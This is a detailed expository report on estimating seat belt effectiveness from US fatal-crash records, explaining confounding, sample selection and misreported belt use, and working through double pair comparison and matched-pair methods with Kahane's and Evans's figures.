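# Estimating seat belt effectiveness from crash data: double pair comparison, its biases, and what it implies for judging AI safety techniques in use

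## Why belted and unbelted people in crashes cannot simply be compared

Seat belt effectiveness is the percentage of deaths among unbelted car occupants that belts would have prevented in the same crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, puts it at about 45 percent for drivers of passenger cars and 60 percent for drivers of light trucks and vans (LTVs, which include pickups and SUVs). *A Preliminary Comparison of Seat Belt Use Coded in Crash Databases* (Kahane, 2018) reports that the agency has kept both figures since the 1980s.

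The physics of why belts help is well understood. Evans (1991), in *Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Devices When Used*, describes a car that hits a rigid barrier at 30 miles per hour. Its front crushes, and the passenger compartment takes about 150 milliseconds to stop. An unbelted occupant keeps moving at close to 30 miles per hour and strikes the steering wheel or instrument panel after about 120 milliseconds, when the compartment is almost stationary. A belt ties the body to the compartment, so the body slows down over a longer time, as the car crushes, and the peak force on it is lower. Belts also keep people from being thrown out of the car.

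None of this gives a figure for seat belt effectiveness, because that depends on which crashes people actually have. We need to estimate how many of the unbelted people who died would have lived if they had worn a belt.

Suppose 1,000 unbelted drivers crash and 20 of them die. Suppose another 1,000 drivers, all belted, go through crashes exactly as bad, and 11 die. The relative risk R is the risk of death when belted divided by the risk when unbelted, here 11/1,000 divided by 20/1,000, or 0.55. Effectiveness is

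E = 100 × (1 − R) = 100 × (1 − 0.55) = 45 percent.

So belts would have saved 9 of the 20 unbelted drivers who died. The other 11 would have died anyway, and the 9 might still have been seriously injured. E is a share of the unbelted deaths, not of all the crashes, and the other 980 of the 1,000 unbelted drivers survived without a belt.

Most of the difficulty is in making sure that the crashes being compared are "exactly as bad". Crash severity means everything about the impact that affects the risk of death, such as the change in speed, the angle and how far the other object pushes into the cabin. Evans points out that a belt's effectiveness has to vary with severity. In the mildest crashes nobody dies, so a belt has no deaths to prevent. Just above the severity at which unbelted people start to die, a belt that works at all prevents every death. In the most violent crashes everyone dies,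 belted or not. The same belt could therefore have an E of 100 percent in one set of crashes and 0 in another. Any single figure is an average over some mix of crashes, and the useful mix is the one that occurs in real traffic.

### No experiment, but a very large file

In a randomised trial, a coin toss would decide who buckled up, so the belted and unbelted groups would on average drive the same way and have equally severe crashes. Nobody runs this trial, because it would mean telling half the participants to ride unprotected and, in most of the United States, to break the law. By December 1995, every state except New Hampshire had some form of belt law (Levitt and Porter, 1999, *Sample Selection in the Estimation of Air Bag and Seat Belt Effectiveness*). The trial would also have to be very large, because few crashes are fatal. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024*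 (2026) estimates that there were 6.18 million police-reported crashes that year, of which 36,297, or about 0.6 percent, were fatal.

Laboratory crash tests are true experiments, but they cover only some of the kinds of crashes that happen on the road. Tests are expensive, so engineers tend to run them at the severities for which they designed the device. Evans suspects this is partly why devices have a history of disappointing results on the road, where many crashes are too violent for any restraint to help. Some fatal crashes are also unlike anything engineers test, such as a train dragging a car along the tracks. Evans cites Huelke and colleagues, who examined 101 front-seat deaths and judged that the restraints then available could not have prevented about half of them.

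That leaves the records of real crashes, in which people chose whether to buckle up. The largest American file on crash deaths is the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), a census of fatal road crashes since 1975. According to Hackney's *Occupant Restraint Usage in Fatal Crashes*, it records every vehicle and every person in each crash, dead or alive, along with the weather, road type, time of day, how badly each person was hurt, and whether each wore a belt.

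FARS is useful because it is large. Partyka (1988), in *Papers on Adult Seat Belts*, a collection of her analyses for NHTSA, used both FARS and the smaller files that trained investigators compile from samples of crashes. One of her sampled datasets covered 34,077 front-seat occupants of cars that needed towing. Even after she weighted it to represent a larger population, it included only 32 deaths among people wearing a lap and shoulder belt. FARS recorded 81,332 deaths among drivers and right-front passengers of cars from 1982 to 1985. Estimating effectiveness for one seat, one type of crash or one class of vehicle requires data on that scale.

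But FARS is poorly suited to the calculation above with 20 and 11 deaths because of who buckles up, which crashes the file includes, and who reports belt use.

### Belt users have different crashes

The easiest estimate compares belt use among the dead with belt use on the road. Among passenger-vehicle occupants killed in 2024 whose belt use was known, 48 percent were unrestrained. NHTSA's survey of belt use found that 91.2 percent of adults in front seats were belted. Dividing each group's share of deaths by its share of people gives 52/91.2, or 0.57, for belted occupants and 48/8.8, or 5.45, for unbelted ones. R is the first figure divided by the second, about 0.10, so E is about 90 percent.

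That is double the accepted figure for cars. A little of the gap may come from mixing sources, since the survey covers front seats and the death count covers all seats, but most of it comes from the method. Evans had already seen estimates as high as 90 percent from this kind of calculation and called them grossly in error. People who wear belts drive more carefully, have fewer crashes, and have milder ones when they do crash. The calculation wrongly attributes the effects of these differences to the belt. Evans quotes O'Day and Flora's answer that "nearly everything" else differs between people who wear restraints and people who don't.

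This is confounding, meaning that something other than the belt differs between the groups and also changes the risk of death. Restricting the comparison to people who have crashed removes the part caused by differences in how often each group crashes, but not the part caused by differences in how severe the crashes are. In Partyka's sample of towed cars, 0.43 percent of the belted occupants died against 1.08 percent of the unbelted, which gives an E of 60 percent. She then reweighted the data so that both groups had the same mix of damage location and depth. The estimate fell to 52 percent when she matched the unbelted to the belted group's crashes, and to 38 percent when she matched the belted to the unbelted group's crashes.

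So between 8 and 22 points of the original 60 came from belted people having less severe crashes. The 52 and the 38 differ because belts really do help less in the worst crashes, and unbelted people have more of those. Even after this adjustment, the belted occupants had slightly gentler impacts (an average speed change of 17.25 kilometres per hour against 18.54), but they were also older and rode in lighter cars, which made them more vulnerable.

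### Crashes that everyone survives are missing

Suppose a driver alone in a car hits a tree. The crash goes into FARS if the driver dies, but not if a belt saves the driver and no one else dies. So among lone drivers in single-car crashes where no one outside the car dies, FARS shows a death rate of 100 percent for both the belted and the unbelted, and simply comparing the two rates gives an E of zero.

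This is an example of sample selection, in which a case enters the records only if the outcome under study occurred. The effect is large in FARS. Levitt and Porter report that almost 90 percent of fatal crashes have exactly one death, and if the person who died in one of these crashes had survived, the crash would not be in the file. FARS includes every crash in which a belted person died but omits many in which a belt saved someone, so a naive comparison makes belts look less effective than they are.

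Partyka showed how large this bias can be by using a file that did not have it. The National Crash Severity Study sampled towed cars regardless of whether their occupants were hurt. Among the badly damaged cars, 13.97 percent of unbelted occupants and 9.79 percent of belted ones had serious injuries or worse, an effectiveness of 30 percent. She then imitated a file with an injury threshold by keeping only those cars in which at least one person had a fatal or incapacitating injury and at least one person died or went to hospital. The rates became 40.53 percent for the unbelted and 57.14 percent for the belted, an apparent effectiveness of minus 41 percent, as if belts caused injuries.

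The belts were the same, and the cars were a subset of the same cars. The exact figure of minus 41 is unreliable because the filter left only 98 belted occupants with known injuries, even in the weighted data, but an error in that direction should be expected from any such filter. Partyka concluded that FARS data are "good for counts, but not for rates". A usable method for FARS therefore has to work with counts of deaths, without needing the number of people who survived comparable crashes.

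FARS includes survivors only when someone else in the crash died. In 2024, 13 percent of the passenger-vehicle occupants who survived fatal crashes were unrestrained, compared with 48 percent of those who died. An editorial note to Hackney's figures points out that these survivors are not a random sample of people in crashes, and that comparing their belt use with that of the dead may mislead.

### Belt use is often hearsay

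The remaining obstacle is misclassification, which means recording an unbelted person as belted, or the reverse. When someone dies at the scene, the police can usually see whether the belt was on. In a less severe crash, the driver has often left the seat before the police arrive, and Kahane explains that investigators then rely mainly on the driver's word. Where the law requires belts, unbelted drivers have a reason to say they were belted, since telling the truth would mean admitting they broke the law.

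The errors therefore occur mostly among survivors, and most of them overstate belt use. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 unbelted drivers and 11 of 1,000 belted drivers died. If 100 of the unbelted survivors tell the police that they were belted, the records show 20 deaths among 900 unbelted drivers and 11 among 1,100 belted ones. R drops from 0.55 to 0.45, and E rises from 45 to 55 percent, although the belts worked no better. *Restraint Use and Effectiveness in Real-World Crashes* (Robertson, 1975) tested this effect on real estimates and found that assuming belt use 5 percent lower than reported changed the effectiveness figure by almost 50 percent.

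Belt use was unknown for 11 percent of the passenger-vehicle occupants who died in 2024, and Levitt and Porter found it missing for 8 percent of the people in their FARS data from the 1990s.

### How far apart the early answers were

Confounding and false reports of belt use both raise the estimate of belt effectiveness, while sample selection lowers it. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel, and the size of each depends on which data file a study used and what it adjusted for. Levitt and Porter report that Robertson cited nineteen studies in 1976 whose estimates of belt effectiveness ranged from 8 to 86 percent.

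Some of that spread reflects real differences between the studies rather than error. Some of the nineteen studies measured injuries instead of deaths, and belts are generally thought to be better at preventing deaths than injuries. The estimates also depend on the mix of crashes. *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt* (Bohlin, 1977), a review from the carmaker Volvo, gave average effectiveness from 24 to 68 percent, depending on the severity and type of accident and on how injuries were classed.

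Some of it was plainly error, however. Robertson's 1975 review found that some studies had left out crashes without injuries, which is sample selection again, and that all of them had at least some over-reporting of belt use. In *Estimates of motor vehicle seat belt effectiveness and use*, Robertson (1976) disputed a publicised claim that belts cut deaths by 70 to 80 percent. He traced the claim to studies with fundamental systematic error, and estimated a 50 percent reduction from previously unanalysed data in three states. That is close to NHTSA's later consensus of 40 to 50 percent, but it would have been hard to know in 1976 that this was the number to believe, because readers had no obvious way to tell whether an estimate was accurate because of sound methods or by luck.

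### Getting by without a measure of severity

Analysts can try to correct for this by comparing people whose crashes were equally severe. The usual measure of severity is delta V, the change in the vehicle's velocity during the crash, but Partyka advised against relying on it. Investigators often could not calculate it, particularly for rollovers and sideswipes, and the missing values were not random. She estimated that lap and shoulder belts were 21 percent effective against death in crashes where delta V was known and 65 percent effective where it was unknown. An analyst who controlled for delta V would therefore have to drop the crashes in which belts appeared to do the most good. She also thought that no adjustment for severity could be definitive, because nobody fully understood how crash force, intrusion, ejection and the occupant's frailty combine.

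Researchers therefore needed a comparison that cancels out crash severity without measuring it. Evans (1986), in *The Effectiveness of Safety Belts in Preventing Fatalities*, used the other people in the car. A driver and a passenger in the same car are in the same crash, so passenger deaths can stand in for crash severity. His method, double pair comparison, uses only counts of deaths, which FARS is well suited to provide. It does not correct for false reports of belt use, and NHTSA found that the method began to produce inflated results shortly after 1985.

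A sensible order is to calculate the estimate first, because the arithmetic is short and shows which counts matter, and then to decide whether a different estimator would use the same records better. The next step is to examine who buckled up, since two people in one car can still differ in age and frailty, and how the police determined who was wearing a belt. The last question is whom the estimate applies to. Partyka's estimates of 52 percent for people who already wore belts and 38 percent for people who did not came from the same data, and a government considering a belt law would want the second.

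## How to calculate belt effectiveness by double pair comparison

In double pair comparison, the person whose belt effect we want to estimate is the subject occupant, here the driver. The control occupant is someone else in the same car, here the right-front passenger. Getting from the records to an estimate takes five steps:

1. Take every car in FARS that had a driver and a right-front passenger, where at least one of the two died and the records give belt use for both.
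2. Sort the cars into four groups: neither person belted, only the driver, only the passenger, or both.
3. In each group, count the drivers who died and the passengers who died. A car in which both died adds one to each count.
4. Pick two groups in which the passengers have the same belt use and the drivers do not, such as "neither" and "only the driver". In each group, divide driver deaths by passenger deaths.
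5. Divide the ratio for belted drivers by the ratio for unbelted drivers. The result is R, and E = 100 × (1 − R).

Double pair comparison needs a second group of cars because the driver and passenger in the first group differ in more than their belts. If belted drivers die half as often as the unbelted passengers next to them, the belt does not necessarily halve the risk. In the 1960s the right-front seat was known as the "suicide seat" because police officers saw more deaths there than in other seats. Evans (2004), in *Gender, age, and alcohol effects on survival*, argues that the passenger's sex could account for this. Usually a man drove and a woman sat beside him, and Evans estimates that women aged 20 to 35 are about 28 percent more likely than men of the same age to die from the same impact. When the two people have the same sex and age, he finds no distinguishable difference between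 the seats.

In cars with belted drivers, the ratio of driver deaths to passenger deaths depends on the seats and the people in them as well as on the driver's belt. Dividing it by the same ratio for cars with unbelted drivers removes the influence of the seats and the people.

### Why crash severity cancels

Consider all crashes of cars with a driver and an unbelted right-front passenger, including those in which nobody died. Let q be the passenger's risk of death in a particular crash, which is almost 0 in a car-park bump and almost 1 when a truck crushes the cabin. Suppose an unbelted driver's risk in the same crash is kq, where k is the same for every crash, and that wearing a belt multiplies the driver's risk by R, making it Rkq.

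The expected number of deaths in a set of crashes is the sum of the individual risks. Let U be the sum of q over crashes with unbelted drivers, and B the sum of q over crashes with belted drivers. Since k and R are the same in every crash, they factor out of the sums.

| Cars | Expected driver deaths | Expected passenger deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver unbelted | k × U | U | k |
| Driver belted | R × k × B | B | R × k |

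Dividing Rk by k leaves R. U and B cancel, so it doesn't matter that belted drivers have fewer and milder crashes, and nobody needs to know how severe the crashes were.

U and B cover all crashes, whereas FARS omits those in which everyone survived. This omission doesn't change the counts of driver and passenger deaths, because a car in which both occupants survived adds to neither.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an unbelted passenger has a 1 percent risk of death in a mild crash and a 20 percent risk in a severe one. Let k be 1.2 and R be 0.5. Unbelted drivers have 10,000 mild and 1,000 severe crashes, so we expect 300 passengers and 360 drivers to die. Belted drivers have 10,000 mild and only 200 severe crashes, so we expect 140 passengers and 84 drivers to die.

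Comparing death rates of 84 in 10,200 for belted drivers and 360 in 11,000 for unbelted drivers gives an apparent effectiveness of 75 percent. Comparing belted drivers only with their own passengers gives a death ratio of 84/140, or 0.6, and an apparent effectiveness of 40 percent. Double pair comparison divides this 0.6 by the same ratio for unbelted drivers, which is 360/300, or 1.2. The result is 0.5, so E is 50 percent, the correct value.

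In reality R varies with severity, so the calculation gives an average of R weighted by q. Since an unbelted driver's risk is kq, this average equals the number of belted drivers who died divided by the number who would have died in the same crashes without belts. That is a sensible definition of R, but the result, like Partyka's 52 percent, applies to the crashes that belted drivers had.

### What has to be true

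The derivation treats k as constant, which cannot be exactly right. In a crash violent enough to kill everyone, both risks are 1, so k must be 1 there, even if it differs in other crashes. The method only requires that the average k, weighted by q, be the same in cars with belted drivers as in cars with unbelted drivers. The averages would differ if, for example, belted drivers tended to carry older passengers.

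The passenger's risk in a given crash also has to be the same whether or not the driver wears a belt. An unbelted driver thrown against the passenger would break this assumption.

The method also requires accurate belt records, which Evans (1999), in *Rear lap/shoulder belt effectiveness estimated using data with miscoded belt use*, calls a crucial assumption. If surviving drivers falsely claim to have been belted, their cars move from one set to the other because the drivers lived, and the calculation does not correct for this.

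The cars all carried a passenger, but most drivers who die are alone, so analysts who use the result usually assume that belts work equally well for lone drivers. *Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Devices When Used* considers two reasons why they might not. In an impact from the right, a passenger cushions an unbelted driver who would otherwise hit the far side of the car, which makes going unbelted slightly less dangerous. Evans estimates that this lowers the effectiveness figure by less than 1 percent. Lone drivers also have more frontal crashes and fewer rollovers, but he calculates that the overall effect is close to zero.

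### The 1977–85 data, worked in full

*Fatality Reduction by Safety Belts for Front-Seat Occupants* (Kahane, 2000) applies the method to FARS data from 1977 to 1985, the last year in which the great majority of states had no belt law. It uses cars of model years 1975 to 1986, which had combined lap and shoulder belts in front. Keeping only those in which both people were aged 14 to 97 leaves 30,665 cars.

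| Belt use | Only driver died | Only passenger died | Both died | Driver deaths | Passenger deaths | Driver deaths ÷ passenger deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither belted | 11,186 | 11,469 | 5,317 | 16,503 | 16,786 | 0.983 |
| Only passenger belted | 300 | 152 | 74 | 374 | 226 | 1.655 |
| Only driver belted | 186 | 487 | 102 | 288 | 589 | 0.489 |
| Both belted | 497 | 653 | 242 | 739 | 895 | 0.826 |

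Each column of deaths is the sum of two columns of cars. For example, in cars where only the driver was belted, 186 drivers died while their passengers survived and 102 died along with their passengers, for a total of 288 driver deaths.

With neither person belted, drivers and passengers died in almost equal numbers, so k is close to 1. Whoever was the only one belted did much better. Using unbelted passengers as the control, the estimate for drivers is

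E = 100 × (1 − 0.489/0.983) = 50.3 percent.

The calculation also works with belted passengers as the control, as long as the passenger is belted in both groups of cars. Unbelted drivers died 1.655 times as often as the belted passengers beside them, and belted drivers 0.826 times as often, so

E = 100 × (1 − 0.826/1.655) = 50.1 percent.

When we estimate the effect of the passenger's belt, the passenger is the subject and the driver is the control, so the ratios are inverted to passenger deaths divided by driver deaths. With unbelted drivers as the control, the ratios are 226/374, or 0.604, for belted passengers and 16,786/16,503, or 1.017, for unbelted passengers. E is therefore 100 × (1 − 0.604/1.017), or 40.6 percent. With belted drivers as the control, the ratios are 895/739, or 1.211, for belted passengers and 589/288, or 2.045, for unbelted passengers, so E is 40.8 percent.

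Grouping the cars in the same table by the driver's belt use alone, ignoring the passenger's, gives a wrong answer. The ratios become 1,027/1,484 and 16,877/17,012, and E falls to 30 percent. This estimate is too low because people in the same car tend to make the same choice about belts. The passenger was belted in 64 percent of the cars with belted drivers but in only 2 percent of the cars with unbelted drivers. The belted drivers' passengers therefore died less often partly because of their own belts, which makes the belted drivers' crashes look milder than they were. Evans considers it crucial to separate controls by belt use for this reason.

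The other shortcut is to calculate death rates from the selected cars. Where the passenger was unbelted, 288 of 775 belted drivers died (37 percent), compared with 16,503 of 27,972 unbelted drivers (59 percent), which suggests an E of 37 percent. Sample selection again biases the estimate, because the table only includes cars in which someone died.

### Combining the estimates

There are now two estimates for drivers and two for passengers. Kahane combines each pair by calculating how many people would have died if nobody had worn a belt and how many if everybody had.

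For drivers, 16,503 and 374 of the deaths were already unbelted. The belted drivers' crashes also killed 589 unbelted and 895 belted passengers. Unbelted drivers die 0.983 times as often as unbelted passengers and 1.655 times as often as belted ones, so with no belts on any driver the total would have been

16,503 + 374 + (0.983 × 589) + (1.655 × 895) = 18,937.

With every driver belted, the same reasoning and unrounded ratios give

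(0.489 × 16,786) + (0.826 × 226) + 288 + 739 = 9,421.

The reduction from 18,937 to 9,421 is 50.25 percent. The actual number of driver deaths was 17,904, so belts prevented about 1,000 driver deaths in these cars and would have prevented about 8,500 more if every driver had worn one.

For passengers, the totals are 19,267 with no belts and 11,442 with all passengers belted, a reduction of 40.61 percent.

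To get a single figure for the front seats, Kahane counts the driver totals three times and the passenger totals once. He does this because the table has one passenger for every driver, whereas in crashes generally drivers outnumber right-front passengers by about three to one. The weighted totals are roughly 76,100 deaths with no one belted and 39,700 with everyone belted, which gives an overall effectiveness of 47.81 percent. Kahane repeated the whole calculation in 2018.

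This weighting reflects how the deaths were distributed between the comparisons, not how precise each estimate is. The comparison with unbelted passengers gets about 90 percent of the weight in the combined driver figure because most passengers were unbelted. The weighting hardly affects the result here because the two estimates, 50.3 and 50.1, are nearly the same. If they had been far apart, the combined figure would mostly have described drivers with unbelted passengers.

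### How precise the answer is

The 50.3 percent estimate is less certain than a file of 30,665 cars might suggest, because the counts are large for unbelted people but small for belted ones. The intervals below are this report's own calculations from Kahane's counts, not NHTSA figures.

Because R is a ratio, its error is easier to handle on a logarithmic scale. If the four counts were independent of each other, the variance of log R would be approximately the sum of their reciprocals:

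1/288 + 1/589 + 1/16,503 + 1/16,786 = 0.00529.

The square root, 0.0727, is the standard error of log R. To get a 95 percent interval for R, we divide and multiply R by e^(1.96 × 0.0727) = 1.153. The interval is 0.431 to 0.574 for R, and so about 43 to 57 percent for E.

But the counts are not independent. If one person in a car has died, the crash was probably severe, so the other person is much more likely to have died than in an average crash. In 102 of the cars with only the driver belted, both people died, and each of these cars added one death to both the driver and passenger counts. When such cars happen to be more or less common, the two counts rise or fall together, so their ratio changes less than it would if they varied separately.

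The correct variance for one group of cars is

(driver-only deaths + passenger-only deaths) / (driver deaths × passenger deaths).

If both people died in every car, the ratio would always be exactly 1, so its error should be zero. This formula would give zero because its numerator would be zero, but the sum of reciprocals would still give a positive error.

Adding the formula's value for the two groups of cars gives

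(186 + 487)/(288 × 589) + (11,186 + 11,469)/(16,503 × 16,786) = 0.00397 + 0.00008 = 0.00405.

The standard error of log R is now 0.0636, so R lies between 0.439 and 0.563, and E between about 44 and 56 percent. The interval is about an eighth narrower than before, with no new data.

The 775 cars in which only the driver was belted contribute 98 percent of the remaining variance in the estimate, and the 27,972 cars in which neither person was belted contribute the other 2 percent. Collecting more cars with two unbelted people would therefore barely improve the estimate. The shortage of belted people also makes Kahane's overall figure vary widely when it is calculated separately for each year. It was 28 percent for 1978, 52 percent for 1981 and 38 percent for 1983, although the belts had hardly changed.

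Kahane also checks the sampling error without relying on a formula. He splits the 1977–85 data into ten random parts by the last digit of the case number and repeats the analysis on each. The ten estimates of overall effectiveness range from 24.4 to 66.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 10.55 points. Dividing by the square root of ten gives a standard error of about 3.3 points for the full data. The paired formula, carried through the weighting, gives about 2.5 points. The two are reasonably close, given that a standard deviation estimated from ten values is imprecise.

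These figures measure only the error from having a limited number of deaths. Kahane treats such bounds as the minimum uncertainty, because they leave out errors in the records and assumptions, which he thinks are basically impossible to quantify. If some of the 288 "belted" drivers were really unbelted, the interval of 44 to 56 percent would be just as narrow but centered on the wrong value.

### Evans's 46 estimates

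Evans published the method and its first application in two papers in the same 1986 issue of *Accident Analysis and Prevention*. The application paper, *The Effectiveness of Safety Belts in Preventing Fatalities*, uses FARS data from 1975 to 1983 on cars of model year 1974 or later. Evans stopped at 1983 because New York introduced the first state belt law the following year. He excluded older cars because many had separate lap and shoulder belts, and the records do not reliably show which of them a person had fastened.

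This left 711 belted drivers and 716 belted right-front passengers who had died, along with more than 30,000 unbelted people. Anyone else in the car could serve as a control, including people in the back and in the middle seats. He sorted the controls by seat, belt use and three age groups, and each type gave a separate estimate of belt effectiveness, 46 in all.

The weighted averages were 42.1 percent for drivers, with a standard error of 3.8, and 39.2 percent for right-front passengers, with a standard error of 4.3. Weighting these by how often people occupy the two seats gave a combined figure of 41.4 percent. Evans gave this a standard error of 3.8. Treating the driver and passenger results as independent would have given 2.8, but they came from the same data. The 4 in his "41 plus or minus 4" is one standard error, so the 95 percent range is roughly 33 to 49 percent.

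Kahane's 47.81 percent is higher, though it comes from the same method and largely the same years. Part of the difference comes from 1985, when the first few belt laws were taking effect and the estimate for that year alone was 55 percent. Without 1985, Kahane gets 44.69 percent. He also did not divide the passengers by age. The remaining difference is small compared with the sampling error of either study.

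Splitting the controls by age matters because people tend to ride with others of their own age. *Age and Fatality Risk from Similar Severity Impacts* (Evans, 2001) shows how to split and pool the controls, though it studies age instead of belts. Evans compares the risk of death of 25-year-old and 20-year-old unbelted male drivers. With unbelted male passengers aged 16 to 24 as the control, the ratio of driver to passenger deaths is 3,365/2,928 for the 25-year-olds and 9,842/9,649 for the 20-year-olds. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives a relative risk of 1.127. He repeats this with seven more groups of passengers, divided by sex and age. The eight results range from 0.995 to 1.348, and their weighted average is also 1.127, with a standard error of 0.037.

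Weighting each result by the inverse of its variance on the logarithmic scale reproduces that average, and gives more weight to results based on many deaths. For the first group of passengers, the four counts alone give a standard error of 0.033, but Evans reports 0.065. The reported standard errors in all eight rows match if each estimate has an additional error of about 5 percent, regardless of the number of deaths. This looks like an allowance for the assumptions not holding exactly, and it stops a very large group from dominating the average. Pooling the results shrinks this extra error too, as if the assumptions failed in a different way for each group, but it would not shrink an error common to all the groups.

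### What agreement between controls can show

If the method works, estimates should agree whether the control is young or old, belted or unbelted, or in the front or the back, because the control's own risk cancels out. If one type of passenger gave an E of 20 percent and another gave 60 percent, with too many deaths in both groups for chance to explain the gap, an assumption must have failed for at least one of them. Kahane takes the closeness of 50.3 and 50.1 percent as a sign that the estimates are robust.

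The agreement is partly luck, though. Given the number of deaths behind each figure, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so even a perfect method would usually give a gap much larger than 0.2 points.

The close match between the two passenger estimates also adds no further evidence. All four estimates use the same four ratios. The relative risk of 50.3 percent effectiveness divided by that of 50.1 percent is

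(0.489 × 1.655) / (0.983 × 0.826) = 0.997,

and dividing the relative risk behind the 40.8 percent estimate by the one behind the 40.6 percent estimate gives exactly the same expression. Once the driver estimates agree, the passenger estimates have to agree as well.

More importantly, estimates from different controls can agree and still share the same error. If surviving drivers falsely claim to have worn belts, the estimate rises whichever passenger serves as the control. This happened in the FARS data for 1986 to 1999, which give an effectiveness for drivers of 62 percent with unbelted passengers as the control and 64 percent with belted ones. NHTSA considers these data inflated.

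A better test is to compare the result with one from a different method, whose errors are likely to be different. When Evans published, NHTSA had already estimated effectiveness at 40 to 50 percent, partly from death rates adjusted for crash severity and not from double pair comparison. Evans combined the two results into an estimate of 43 percent, plus or minus 3, which matches treating NHTSA's range as 45 percent with a standard error of 5. That is a generous reading of a range that rested partly on judgement, but the agreement between the two methods is still better evidence than any number of additional passengers from the same data file.

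Evans and Frick (1986), in *Safety Belt Effectiveness in Preventing Driver Fatalities*, made a similar comparison when they examined 13 factors that might change how well belts work. Double pair comparison showed no systematic effect of the car's mass on belt effectiveness. An earlier study that used pedestrian deaths to estimate how often different cars crash had also shown no such effect. Evans and Frick found belts more effective in single-car crashes than in two-car crashes, and they thought this probably reflected differences in the direction of impact.

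The method has also passed a test on a question other than belts. In *Gender and Age Influence on Fatality Risk from the Same Physical Impact*, Evans and Gerrish compared the male and female drivers of cars that had collided with each other. They found that the risk of death from the same impact was 22 percent higher for women, plus or minus 9, which is compatible with the 28 percent from double pair comparison. This supports using the other person in the car as a measure of severity. It is much weaker evidence that the belt records are accurate, since the police are far less likely to get someone's sex wrong than to believe a false claim about a seat belt.

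Finally, the method gives different estimates for different restraints. If it returned about 40 percent for all of them, it would be useless even if its estimates agreed. *Rear Compared to Front Seat Restraint System Effectiveness in Preventing Fatalities* (Evans, 1987) applied it to back seat belts, which at the time were lap belts that left the upper body free. The paper estimated their effectiveness at 18 ± 9 percent, compared with 41 ± 4 percent for lap and shoulder belts in front seats.

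## Other estimators for the same fatal-crash records

Double pair comparison needs a passenger in every car, but most drivers who die are alone. It also becomes unwieldy when an analyst adjusts for age, sex, air bags and direction of impact all at once, because each of these splits the death counts into smaller groups. Two other approaches use the same FARS records. Matched-pair cohort methods, which epidemiologists also use to study twins, compare occupants only within the same vehicle and make it easier to adjust for many characteristics. Levitt and Porter's method compares people in different vehicles, so it can include lone drivers.

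### Comparing the belted and unbelted person in one car

The simplest estimate of R uses only the cars in which one of the two front-seat occupants wore a belt and the other did not. Because both people went through the same crash, R can be estimated as the number of belted people who died divided by the number of unbelted people who died.

Mantel-Haenszel stratification, which treats each car as a separate small study and then pools the results, reduces to this estimator when every car holds two people. Cars in which both people or neither wore a belt drop out, because they offer no comparison between a belted and an unbelted person.

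Kahane's counts for 1977 to 1985 include 775 cars in which only the driver was belted and 526 in which only the passenger was. In these cars, 288 belted drivers and 226 belted passengers died, for a total of 514. In the same cars, 589 + 374 = 963 unbelted occupants died. R is 514/963, or 0.534, so E is 46.6 percent. Kahane got 47.81 percent for the front seats from the same records using double pair comparison. His figure is a little higher mainly because he gave drivers, for whom belts worked better, three times the weight of passengers.

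### Why cars with two survivors carry no information on R

FARS leaves out cars in which both people survived, unless someone else died in the crash. Cummings and McKnight (2004), in *Analysis of matched cohort data*, show with a few lines of algebra why this doesn't matter for R. Sort every car with one belted and one unbelted occupant by who died:

| Outcome | Label | Cars in Kahane's data |
|---|---|---|
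| Both died | A | 176 |
| Only the belted person died | B | 338 |
| Only the unbelted person died | C | 787 |
| Both survived | D | unknown |

Let N be the total, A + B + C + D. The belted people's risk of death is (A + B)/N and the unbelted people's risk is (A + C)/N. Each car contributes one person to each group, so both risks have the same denominator, and it cancels when we divide:

R = (A + B)/(A + C) = 514/963.

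D appears only in N, so R is the same whether 1,000 or 1,000,000 cars had two survivors. The two risks themselves do depend on D, so we can learn from these records that belts roughly halved the risk, but not what either risk was.

Cummings and McKnight use 311 pairs of Australian twins as an example from outside road safety. In each pair, one twin had used cannabis before age 17 and the other had not. Later, 149 of the early users and 82 of their twins used cocaine, so the relative risk was 149/82, or 1.8. Deleting the 141 pairs in which neither twin used cocaine does not change it.

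Pairs in which both people died affect R, but conditional logistic regression, the usual tool for matched case-control studies, drops every pair in which the two people had the same outcome. It estimates the odds ratio, B/C, which here is 338/787, or 0.43. Someone who mistook this for R would report an effectiveness of 57 percent instead of 47. The odds ratio is close to R when the outcome is rare. Death is rare in crashes as a whole, but the two measures differ here because deaths are concentrated in crashes so severe that both people are likely to die. For the twins, the odds ratio is 4.2 and the relative risk is 1.8.

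### When one seat is more dangerous than the other

*Matched-pair cohort methods in traffic crash research* (Cummings, McKnight and Weiss, 2003) uses simulated and real crashes to review three ways of analysing pairs of people in the same car. The methods differ mainly in how they deal with seat position, which is never the same for both people in a pair.

Mantel-Haenszel stratification ignores it, and can therefore give a biased estimate if one seat is more dangerous. Suppose that drivers have 1.5 times the risk of their passengers in the same crash, and that belts halve the risk in either seat. Suppose also that drivers buckle up much more often than passengers:

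| Cars | Belted deaths | Unbelted deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Only driver belted | 150 drivers | 200 passengers |
| Only passenger belted | 20 passengers | 60 drivers |
| Total | 170 | 260 |

The estimate of R is 170/260, or 0.65, so E comes out at 35 percent instead of 50. Most of the belted people were in the more dangerous seat, which makes belts look less effective than they are. If the crashes with only a belted passenger had been as numerous and as severe as those with only a belted driver, 100 belted passengers and 300 unbelted drivers would have died in them. R would then be 250/500, the correct value. The bias therefore requires both a difference in risk between the seats and an imbalance in who is belted. Kahane's data have some imbalance, but the simple calculation did well on them because there was almost no difference in risk between the seats. Drivers and passengers died in nearly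 equal numbers when neither wore a belt.

Age and sex cause the same problem. If the belted person is usually a man and the unbelted person a woman, the estimate counts his lower risk of dying from the same impact as an effect of the belt. An analyst using Mantel-Haenszel can keep only pairs of the same sex and similar age, but this discards most of the data.

Double pair comparison removes the average effect of seat, age and sex if the people in the two groups of cars are alike. But Cummings and colleagues point out in their review that the division does not fully remove the difference between the seats if that difference depends on some feature of the car or the crash that is correlated with belt use.

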